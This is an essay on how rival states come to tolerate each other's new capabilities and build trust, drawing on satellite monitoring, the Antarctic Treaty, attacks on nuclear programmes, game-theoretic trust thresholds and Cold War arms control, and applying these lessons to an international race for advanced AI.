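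Moscow also objected to satellite reconnaissance, and in 1962 it proposed a United Nations declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory. The United States replied that space, like the high seas, was open to everyone, and that observing from there broke no law. The Soviet position was awkward, since Sputnik had crossed dozens of countries in 1957 without anyone's permission. The Soviet Union also began flying its own photographic satellites in 1962. It dropped its demand the next year, and by the mid-1960s its protests had largely stopped.

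In 1972 the two governments replaced this silence with a written promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. The agreements that ended the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", a deliberately vague term for monitoring tools such as satellites, radars and receivers that pick up signals from missile tests. Each also promised not to deliberately hide its weapons from the other's tools. These promises covered only monitoring that complied with international law, so they did not legalise flights like the U-2's.

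By then the Soviet Union could have resisted, because it had been testing a satellite that could destroy other satellites since the late 1960s. It held back partly because the same freedom let it watch the United States and China, and partly because attacking a satellite could have looked like the first move in a nuclear war.

American discretion made it easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate being photographed from space, a practice it would have found humiliating to endorse. In 1972, American officials worried that openly acknowledging the photography would disturb the Soviets, and the United States did not acknowledge it until 1978.

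The satellites could count missile silos only because each side let the other's satellites pass overhead, so both had to acquiesce to monitoring before it could support any trust. With AI, a state would likewise have to tolerate monitoring of its data centres before the results could reassure anyone. It would probably find this harder to accept, because a satellite reveals much less than an inspector inside the building.

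### Setting claims aside in Antarctica

On-site inspection began earlier in Antarctica than in nuclear arms control. In the 1950s seven countries had claims to parts of the continent, and those of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none, but reserved the right to make their own.

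In December 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Under Article IV, no party gave up its claim to territory or recognised anyone else's. No party could make a new claim, and nothing anyone did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken a claim.

That last provision removes the danger Thailand ran into over the Preah Vihear map. Under Article IV, Britain could say nothing while Argentina built a station on land both claimed, and its own claim would be no weaker.

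Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gave each of the original parties the right to send observers to any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica at any time. American observers visited Soviet bases there in 1964, long before either country allowed such visits to its missile sites.

Negotiators could use a similar clause for AI, under which a state might tolerate a rival's deployment for agreed purposes without conceding that the rival had any right to go further. But Antarctica was an easy case. No government's security depended on it, and the balance of power between the claimants changed little while their claims were frozen. An advanced AI system could transform that balance even if every state's legal position stayed the same.

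### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel made the best-known preventive attack in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iran had bombed the same reactor the year before and done little damage. Osirak was officially a civilian facility, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was monitoring it. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that inaction would have led to another Holocaust.

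The raid killed 11 people and destroyed its target, but how much it achieved is still in dispute. France refused to help the Iraqi nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq rebuilt it at other sites. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States missed some of these facilities because it did not know they existed. RAND concludes that ending a state's nuclear programme by force generally means also replacing its government, which usually requires an invasion.

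In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria before it started operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple, but refused because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel after the strike.

Iran's nuclear programme was larger and better protected. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium-enriching centrifuges around 2010. Assassins killed several nuclear scientists, and explosions damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. None of this stopped the programme. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States followed with strikes on Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain.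 Both countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, as part of a much wider war.

The 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme but also made it harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. An attack can therefore end the verification that a later agreement would need.

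Other governments came close to attacking but held back. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, and Washington declined. In 1994 American officials were ready to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, until a diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

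### What predicts an attack

To look for a general pattern, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2010). Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen actual attacks on such facilities since 1941. Most took place during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two in peacetime, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

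Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical tests pointed to three main predictors. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result would hold with different data or methods.

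Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter states. This is hard to reconcile with the American decision on China, Bush's refusal over Syria or India's hesitation over Kahuta. Part of the explanation may be that their main question covered both attacks and serious plans to attack, so Kennedy's planning and Israel's raid on Osirak both count as positive cases, even though only Israel dropped bombs. Governments may draw up plans because they fear a rival, then leave many of them unused because of doubts and the likely consequences.

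In 2012 they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran's facilities were scattered, some were probably secret, and Israel and Iran had never directly fought a war. Israel and the United States did attack in 2025, but only after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024. The 2012 emphasis on past fighting holds up fairly well, but the expectation that poor odds of success would hold attackers back does less well, since the programme they attacked was dispersed.

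Cross-country analyses published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. If AI followed this pattern, the most dangerous period would be just before deployment.

### Which conditions for acceptance AI might remove

States were most tempted to attack when the risk was low. Israel could bomb Iraq and Syria without fearing nuclear retaliation, whereas an American war on the Soviet Union would have endangered Western Europe. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a worried government would probably try covert sabotage before missile strikes.

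States were also more likely to accept a rival's new capability when they doubted that an attack would succeed. Iraq's Osirak reactor was a single building in a known location, whereas the United States had misidentified a major Chinese nuclear plant. Large data centres are easy to find, as Osirak was, but their owner can copy a trained model's files to another site, and bombing would not erase what researchers have learned. An attacker could therefore destroy a data centre without knowing whether it had stopped the deployment.

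The accepting states usually had time to adapt. Britain adjusted over decades. After China's test, American officials did not expect missiles based in China to be able to reach the United States until the 1970s. AI might give states much less time, unless progress stays gradual.

AI most threatens a state's expectation of a tolerable future. The United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority after China's nuclear test, and Britain expected to remain a great power alongside a friendly America. A government that expected its rival's AI to leave it permanently helpless would have no such reassurance. It might then attack despite serious consequences and a poor chance of success, as Israel did against Iran.

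Such expectations can be wrong, but officials can test them. Kennedy called a nuclear China intolerable before anyone in his government had systematically studied what China could do with a bomb. Robert Johnson's studies, which were much less alarming, were available to the White House when President Johnson decided not to attack. A government worried about a rival's AI could commission the same kind of study before planning any sabotage, to learn what the system would let the rival do, how soon, and what the government's own forces could still prevent.

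## What trust between rival states is and how much of it cooperation requires

The probability q in the earlier example depended partly on checks and penalties, but trust concerns only what the other state wants.

Two states can fail to reach an agreement that both prefer to hostility, because each fears that the other would sign and then cheat. Andrew Kydd uses game theory to study how much trust would overcome that fear. Some leaders still doubt that trust matters. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, as saying of another leader that "the real question is not whether we trust him" but whether some agreement would leave both sides better off.

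### The assurance game

Kydd starts from the assurance game, also called the stag hunt. The second name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky retell in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024). Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

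In the version for states, each chooses to cooperate or to be hostile without knowing what the other will choose. A state's payoff is

- R if both cooperate,
- T if it exploits a rival that cooperates,
- P if both are hostile,
- S if it cooperates and the rival exploits it.

Every state likes S least. A trustworthy state prefers R to T, meaning that it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than take advantage of it. An untrustworthy state prefers T to R and does best by being hostile whatever its rival does. Two untrustworthy states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both end up hostile although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. Two trustworthy states would cooperate if each knew the other was trustworthy, but neither knows this.

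### The trust threshold

Let t be the probability that a trustworthy state gives to its rival being trustworthy too. It expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to exploit it. Cooperating is then worth tR + (1 − t)S on average, and hostility is worth tT + (1 − t)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

t(R − T) ≥ (1 − t)(P − S)

The left side is what the state gains by cooperating with a trustworthy rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with an untrustworthy rival, weighted in the same way. Solving for t gives the trust threshold:

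t* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Suppose that R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. The threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), so the state needs to be 67% sure that its rival is trustworthy. If S falls to −10, because the state expects that a cheating rival would dominate it permanently, the threshold rises to 12 / (1 + 12), or 92%. The state needs to be more certain because it has much more to lose if it is wrong, even though the rival is no less trustworthy than before.

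| Change to the example | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| None (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) | 67% |
| Mutual cooperation is better (R = 6) | 40% |
| Exploiting the rival brings less (T = 2) | 50% |
| Mutual hostility is worse (P = 1) | 50% |
| Cheating by the rival does great harm (S = −10) | 92% |
| Cheating by the rival does ten times that harm (S = −100) | 99% |

These numbers are invented, but the directions of the effects hold generally. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same effects, stating that cooperation is more likely when exploitation harms the victim little and benefits the exploiter little, and when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual hostility.

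### Whether a race for advanced AI is an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think racing could start a war between great powers, produce a system nobody can control, or give whoever runs the system enough power to end democracy at home. Given these dangers, a state that believed its rival would hold back would prefer to hold back too.

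This makes cooperation possible but not easy. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting the rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being exploited. With these payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of only 11%. But they also assume that states care most about survival and would count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If being exploited is worth −100 instead of 0, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the threshold rises to 93%.

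They could fairly answer that a race would also be a catastrophe. If mutual racing is worth −99, the threshold falls back to 11%, because the state now loses very little by trusting an untrustworthy rival. The threshold therefore depends on how much worse subordination would be than a race, so a government that fears both about equally needs little trust.

Another of their examples shows how demanding the requirement can be. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one of its own, it will build one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

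Trust would help in only some kinds of race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to pause or race, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four situations, depending on the costs and on how far ahead the leader is. In the first, both states fear catastrophe enough that each pauses whatever the other does. In the second, both fear it too little and they race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In the third, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. In the fourth, both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will race, so reassurance could decide the outcome.

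Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. This fits the formula, since a smaller advantage for the winner generally means a smaller loss for the state that paused. Persuading a rival that it could tolerate coming second might help an agreement as much as persuading it of one's good intentions.

### Why both sides need trust

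A state that is above its own threshold may still have to be hostile. Suppose everyone knows A is trustworthy, but A thinks B probably is not. A will protect itself, and B, expecting this, will do the same even if it would have preferred to cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that peace in this game therefore requires enough trust on both sides. Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because if each state expects the other to be hostile, both do best by being hostile.

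*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) describes an even more fragile case, in which states are slightly unsure whether current military technology favours the attacker. A state with clear evidence that it does will be hostile. A state with slightly more reassuring evidence worries that its rival has seen the clear evidence, and so protects itself. A third, with better evidence still, worries that its rival is in the second state's position. The fear can spread up this chain until nobody cooperates, even states that are certain they can trust each other. In many versions of the model, letting the two sides talk first does not help. The result assumes that hostility is a fairly safe choice, which is less plausible where it could mean nuclear war. But the result is worrying for AI, since governments know little about how much advantage an early deployment would bring.

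Acting in turn can reduce the trust required. If A moves first and B can see what A did, A knows that B would answer hostility with hostility, so A weighs the risk of cooperating against P alone. A's threshold becomes (P − S) / (R − S), which is 50% in the basic example instead of 67%. This advantage depends on B seeing A's move correctly. If B mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one 10% of the time and retaliates, A's threshold rises to 56%. With S at −10, the same error rate raises it to 95%, which is higher than if the two had acted simultaneously.

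The effects of such a mistake depend on who knows about it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, if both players can see how the second one read the first one's move, two trustworthy players eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If that reading stays private, a single error can lead to lasting conflict, because the first player cannot tell whether the other is hostile or reacting to something it thought it saw. A government that suspects a violation therefore has good reason to tell its rival what it believes it has seen.

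### Costly signals

If trust starts well below the threshold, a mere promise or threat will not change it much. A state can raise trust with a costly signal, an act it would be less willing to take if it meant to exploit its rival.

Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains why he expects them to be more willing. Both kinds of state suffer equally when a rival exploits them. But an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up the gain from cheating, which a trustworthy state doesn't want, so the trustworthy state will accept somewhat more risk.

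In Kydd's model, the two states play a smaller round before the main one, which might be a limited agreement on something both care about. The stakes of this first round have to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would rather cheat at once than pretend to be trustworthy, and small enough that a trustworthy state will risk cooperating.

In an illustration with the payoffs from the basic example, trust is 30%, well short of the 67% needed, and the first round has a fraction α of the main round's stakes. An untrustworthy state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 4 from exploiting its rival and 3 from mutual cooperation.

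A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round has a 30% chance of turning a hostile main round (worth 2) into a cooperative one (worth 4), so its expected gain there is 0.6. Its expected loss in the first round is α(0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1), or 1.1α. It will therefore cooperate in the first round if α is below about 0.55.

An untrustworthy state can also expect to gain 0.6 later by pretending to be trustworthy, since it would then exploit its rival and get 4 instead of 2. But pretending lowers its expected payoff from the first agreement by α(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1), or 1.7α, so it pretends only if α is below about 0.35. A first agreement with stakes between 35% and 55% of the main one's would therefore reveal whether each state is trustworthy.

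According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd concludes that two states that want only security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". In the model, there is always some range of stakes for a first agreement that works, but it can be tiny. If trust starts at 5%, the first agreement's stakes must be between 5.1% and 5.4% of the main one's. If trust is 30% but S is −10, the range is 6.9% to 7.4%. No negotiator could measure the value of an AI agreement that precisely. So where states fear permanent subordination, a first step may reveal nothing if it is modest and be too frightening to take if it is slightly bolder.

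### How much one signal can change

Outside the model, signals are rarely conclusive, because some untrustworthy states send them and some trustworthy ones do not. Bayes's rule determines how much a signal should change a belief.

Suppose 30 of 100 possible rivals are trustworthy, and 90% of trustworthy states but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would take a certain step. Then 27 trustworthy rivals and 14 untrustworthy ones would take it. A state that sees its rival take this step should now put its trust at 27 out of 41, or 66%. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise it to 90%.

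One signal therefore raises the state's trust to just below the 67% threshold, and two raise it to just below the 92% threshold. If the rival had the chance to take the step and did not, trust should fall from 30% to 5%.

The ratio of 90 to 20 matters more than how generous the act looks. If untrustworthy states were as likely as trustworthy ones to take the step, trust would stay at 30%. The signals also need to be independent. A government short of money might cut its missiles and its navy in the same year, and a rival that counted these cuts as two separate signals would trust it too much.

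The starting figure of 30% is invented, and there is no accepted way to measure one government's trust in another. Past conflict probably lowers such trust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that exposure to conflict in Africa between 1400 and 1700 predicts lower trust there today. That finding is about trust between people, however, and governments may forget conflict faster or more slowly.

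### Why good intentions are hard to signal

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it systematically harder to show good intentions than to show that they are willing to fight. A government can make a threat believable by issuing it in public, because voters may punish a leader who backs down. A government that means to fight loses nothing by doing this. Making a promise in public rarely makes it believable to a rival, because voters who dislike the rival have little reason to punish a leader for breaking it.

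States that want to reassure a rival usually have to give something up, for instance by cutting forces, passing over an easy chance to expand or choosing defensive weapons over more efficient offensive ones. These steps also weaken them against third countries. An honest state may therefore avoid them, and its rival cannot tell whether it did so out of caution or bad intentions. If the United States slowed its AI work to reassure China, it would also have to consider what Russia might do with the time.

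The receiver of a friendly act may also not know which of the sender's goals it reflects, as Yoder points out. For example, a Chinese official could reasonably have learned something about OpenAI's caution from its training pause in the summer of 2026, but almost nothing about whether the American government would exploit a lead. The official would have learned more about that from a pause that Washington ordered and offered to China as part of a bargain.

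If Yoder is right, rivals in an AI race will find it easier to convince each other that they would sabotage a dangerous project than that they would use their own project responsibly. Threats may then dominate the relationship even when both governments would prefer an agreement.

### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer paired players at random and assigned each one a type, either "benign", with the payoffs of a trustworthy state, or "hostile". Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds.

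In the main round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting a cooperative partner, $0.33 if both were hostile and nothing if the partner exploited them. By the formula above, the threshold is therefore 50%. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the main round. Between the rounds, the players learned what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were.

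The signals worked in the direction Kydd's model predicts. At the lowest first-round stakes, benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated, so cooperating was only weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, the share was nearly 85%. Players' trust also rose more after a riskier gesture. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the first round had intermediate stakes.

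But cooperation was much rarer than predicted. The model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of starting trust combined, the cooperation rate was just over 40% at the most favorable level of stakes. Even when players began with a two-thirds chance of a benign partner, the rate peaked at 54%. When they began with a one-third chance, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Low starting trust was therefore a much bigger obstacle than Kydd's argument would lead one to expect.

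Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. When cooperating was the rational choice, benign players were still hostile in the first round 43.4% of the time. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for hostility. The players who wrongly chose hostility also learned less from a partner's cooperation, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

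It is uncertain how far these results apply to governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably reason more carefully than students, which would make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. Governments also have intelligence services, months to deliberate, and the ability to talk to each other, which the players lacked. But a player who misjudged a partner lost less than two dollars, and nobody had to answer to a legislature or an army. The players also knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance of a benign partner. The experiment is decent evidence that people understand costly signals but respond to them too weakly, though its percentages are not a reliable guide to how Washington and Beijing would behave.

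### Psychology, institutions and bonds between leaders

Kydd's model assumes that states read signals correctly. Larson (1997), however, argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that governments often fail to cooperate even when their aims are compatible, because policy-makers misjudge the other side's motives and dismiss its friendly gestures. Some leaders also encourage distrust of a foreign enemy because it helps them justify their rule. Larson calls a failure to cooperate a "missed opportunity" when both sides would have preferred some available agreement to none.

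The updating example shows how much such a bias could matter. If an official believes that half of untrustworthy states would send the signal, when only a fifth would, the same signal raises trust from 30% to 44% instead of 66%. Larson recommends either a series of small agreements that let each side test the other at little risk, or unilateral concessions that form part of a consistent policy. The first remedy is close to Kydd's advice, but the reasoning is different. Kydd wants a single well-chosen step that an untrustworthy state would refuse to take, whereas a biased official may need to see many steps before changing an opinion. The pessimistic players in the laboratory fit Larson's account better than Kydd's.

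In *Building Trust*, Hoffman defines one government as trusting another when it predicts that the other will at least do no harm with its discretion over the first government's interests. He argues that governments fear domination from outside and political challengers at home, and that trusting relationships develop after agreements protect them from both. These agreements guarantee each government a voice in joint decisions and include concessions that help it placate domestic opponents.

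This reverses the order that *The Closing Window* proposed, in which major powers need some trust before they can agree to verification. In the assurance game, a guaranteed voice makes S less bad. If it raised S from −10 to 0, the threshold would fall from 92% to 67% without either state trusting the other more. This is a reason to give rivals a real say over permitted uses in an AI agreement. The commitment problem would remain, though, because the leading state would still have to honour the guarantee after deployment.

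Wheeler, who studies the bonds that leaders of hostile states can form, sees trust as more than prediction. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished trusting someone to behave in a certain way, as passengers trust a pilot to land safely, from trusting someone to do what is right. The second kind involves obligation, so a leader who breaks that trust wrongs someone as well as surprising them. A sense of obligation could sustain an agreement when the payoffs alone would favour cheating.

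Personal trust is also hard to transfer. Trust between two presidents ends when one of them leaves office, and it does not bind the engineers or generals who run an AI system. In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) suggest that world politics also depends on "system trust", confidence in the international order that does not rest on any particular leader. An agreement meant to last decades would need something like system trust.

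### Whether today's intentions say anything about tomorrow's

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists that includes John Mearsheimer, think efforts to build trust between rival states are largely futile. They argue that a prudent government should assume the worst, because it can never be sure of another state's intentions, those intentions can change, and no higher authority will rescue it if it guesses wrong.

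Yoder and Haynes reply that uncertainty does not require a rational state to assume the worst. Assuming the worst means acting as if t were zero whatever the evidence, including costly signals. It also means accepting permanent mutual hostility to avoid a risk that may be small. Uncertainty justifies hostility only when trust is below the threshold. They think offensive realism may still describe how some people behave, as their experiment suggests, but they reject it as advice.

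A trustworthy rival may not stay trustworthy, and the model can partly account for this. Suppose that a state is 95% sure of its rival today and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a trustworthy rival will turn untrustworthy for good. In ten years its trust will have fallen to 78%, which is still enough for an agreement with a threshold of 67% but not for one with a threshold of 92%. Rivals may also become more trustworthy. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models states whose preferences shift as they deal with each other. It finds that a well-meaning state may have reason to keep cooperating with an unfriendly one in the hope of winning it over, though conflict between well-meaning states can still occur.

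Under most agreements, a state that notices its rival changing can withdraw and rearm, so it needs to trust the rival only for as long as withdrawing and rearming would take. If an AI deployment removed that option, rivals would already have to trust every future government of the leading state when they agreed to it.

The leader's conduct before deployment would also be weak evidence of its intentions. Yoder notes that a rising state with hostile aims has strong reasons to behave well while others could still stop it. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell from China's cooperative behaviour whether it had peaceful aims or was waiting until it was stronger. A state about to deploy a decisive AI system would be an extreme case of this problem.

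The leader would send a more informative signal by giving up some of its future freedom to exploit others, such as by sharing access to the system while its rivals can still use that access to keep up. A leader that planned to dominate its rivals would lose much more by this than one with no such plan.

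## How rival states built trust in nuclear arms control

In 1963, and again in the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear weapons although each thought the other was capable of cheating. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, opened them to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s. These governments tried to reduce suspicion through unilateral gestures, concessions, joint scientific work and inspection. They often used several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked.

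### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, noticed that the two sides in the Cold War quickly copied each other's hostile moves, and thought they might copy friendly ones too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports a talk in which he cited an early sign of this. The Soviet Union had released the crew of an American RB-47 spy plane, and Kennedy had repeated that U-2 flights over Soviet territory had ended.

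In a 1962 book, Osgood turned the idea into a strategy, "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT. One government publicly announces a friendly step, carries it out and invites its rival to reciprocate. If the rival does, the first government takes a somewhat bigger step. According to the rules quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should cover science, culture and economics as well as weapons, and should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. Bunn (2023) adds in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that Osgood wanted a "measured response" to any aggression, firm enough to show that the policy was not weakness but mild enough to leave room for progress.

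Osgood wanted each early step to be too small to endanger the country taking it. This is sensible, but it makes each step weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because a state planning to exploit its rival could also take a small step at little risk. Repeating the steps partly makes up for this. Suppose that 95% of trustworthy states and 80% of untrustworthy ones would take a given small step. Seeing one such step raises a rival's confidence that the state is trustworthy only from 30% to 34%, while seeing ten raises it to about 70%, provided each is an independent choice. In practice a government that fakes one step will often fake the next, so the real gain would be smaller.

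Persistence also did well in a simulation of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* reports that Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman compared several strategies and found that a version of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation worked best.

### Kennedy's test halt

Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy announced in *American University Commencement* (1963) that talks with the Soviets would open in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too.

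The Soviet government stopped jamming foreign radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and its two main newspapers printed the full text. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed on a hotline, and in August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bunn writes that both sides then cut their production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), trimmed their military budgets and pulled some troops back from the front line in Central Europe. The two governments discussed these cuts informally beforehand but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

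The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this episode "the Kennedy experiment" and read it as a success for GRIT, since the Soviets had answered American steps roughly in proportion. He thought this success led to its end, because Moscow began to offer initiatives of its own and Washington had to match them or damage the new goodwill. The administration did not want to go further, with West Germany objecting more and more bitterly and an election coming.

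It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, describes Kennedy as familiar with Osgood's book. Both accounts could be true, since Kennedy could have known the book without following its strategy.

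The speech also surprised Moscow less than GRIT's rules require. Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before he gave it, and American University's *Norman Cousins* describes how Cousins, a magazine editor, acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) overstates GRIT's role in crediting it with bringing the rivals to the negotiating table, because they had been negotiating a test ban on and off since 1958.

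The halt was a weak signal of good intentions. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and could have started again at any time. The Soviet Union had already ended one such halt. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the two countries stopped testing in 1958, after months of hurried tests, and that the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, after nearly three years.

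The 1963 treaty required little trust because, as Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) points out, each side could monitor it without inspectors on the other's soil. Underground tests were harder to monitor because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

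Khrushchev may have sent a stronger signal by signing at all. Wang (2020) finds that the treaty worsened already strained relations between the Soviet Union and China, which was developing its own bomb and saw the ban as aimed at it. A Soviet leader who wanted only a pause before the next confrontation with Washington would have had less reason to accept worse relations with China.

### Gorbachev's concessions and how Washington read them

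Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear testing that August. He continued the halt until February 1987, although the United States never joined it.

The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. Gorbachev could end it whenever he liked, and in March 1986 he promised to extend it only until the next American test. Schneider and colleagues note that the political scientist Alexander George thought it carried too many conditions to count as GRIT. If 90% of trustworthy states and 80% of untrustworthy ones would have declared a similar moratorium, an official who saw a 10% chance that Moscow was trustworthy should have raised that estimate to only 11%. Reagan's officials were therefore right to learn little from the moratorium, though it did make cooperation between scientists possible.

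The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 1,800 missiles and the United States fewer than 900. Gorbachev had also dropped his demand that Washington first accept limits on its missile defence programme. Kydd calls the treaty the first important costly signal of this period, since a government hoping to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep those missiles. Sceptics objected that the Soviet army was still much larger than NATO's, and that the treaty removed weapons that had helped to deter it.

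In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would withdraw from Afghanistan, and the last of them left a year later. Giving up a war is harder to do just for show than signing a treaty. Some American officials had been sure the withdrawal would not happen. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, lost a $25 bet with a State Department colleague that the Soviets would stay.

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, puts the cuts at 20% more than the West had ever demanded in negotiations. A CIA official told the Senate that if his analysts had predicted this a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". Gorbachev had won his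 own military's agreement only by outlining the plan without the numbers.

The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the announcement was sincere but did not conclude that the Soviet Union had changed. In January 1989 Scowcroft suggested on television that Gorbachev was running a "peace offensive" to divide the Western alliance. In May Bush said of Soviet assurances that "promises are never enough". In a directive that September, he called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow would find very hard to reverse. Bush began to revise his opinion when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December, a year after the speech.

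Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance between 1955 and 1988, and judged that American leaders recognised five of them as sincere. In his account, they tended to do so when they could see a Soviet leader risking his own position, for example by angering the generals. What the Soviet Union as a whole gave up mattered less. In 1955 Moscow withdrew its troops from Austria, a step Eisenhower had publicly said would prove its good faith. His officials dismissed it anyway, because they saw no sign that the Soviet leaders had lost anything by it.

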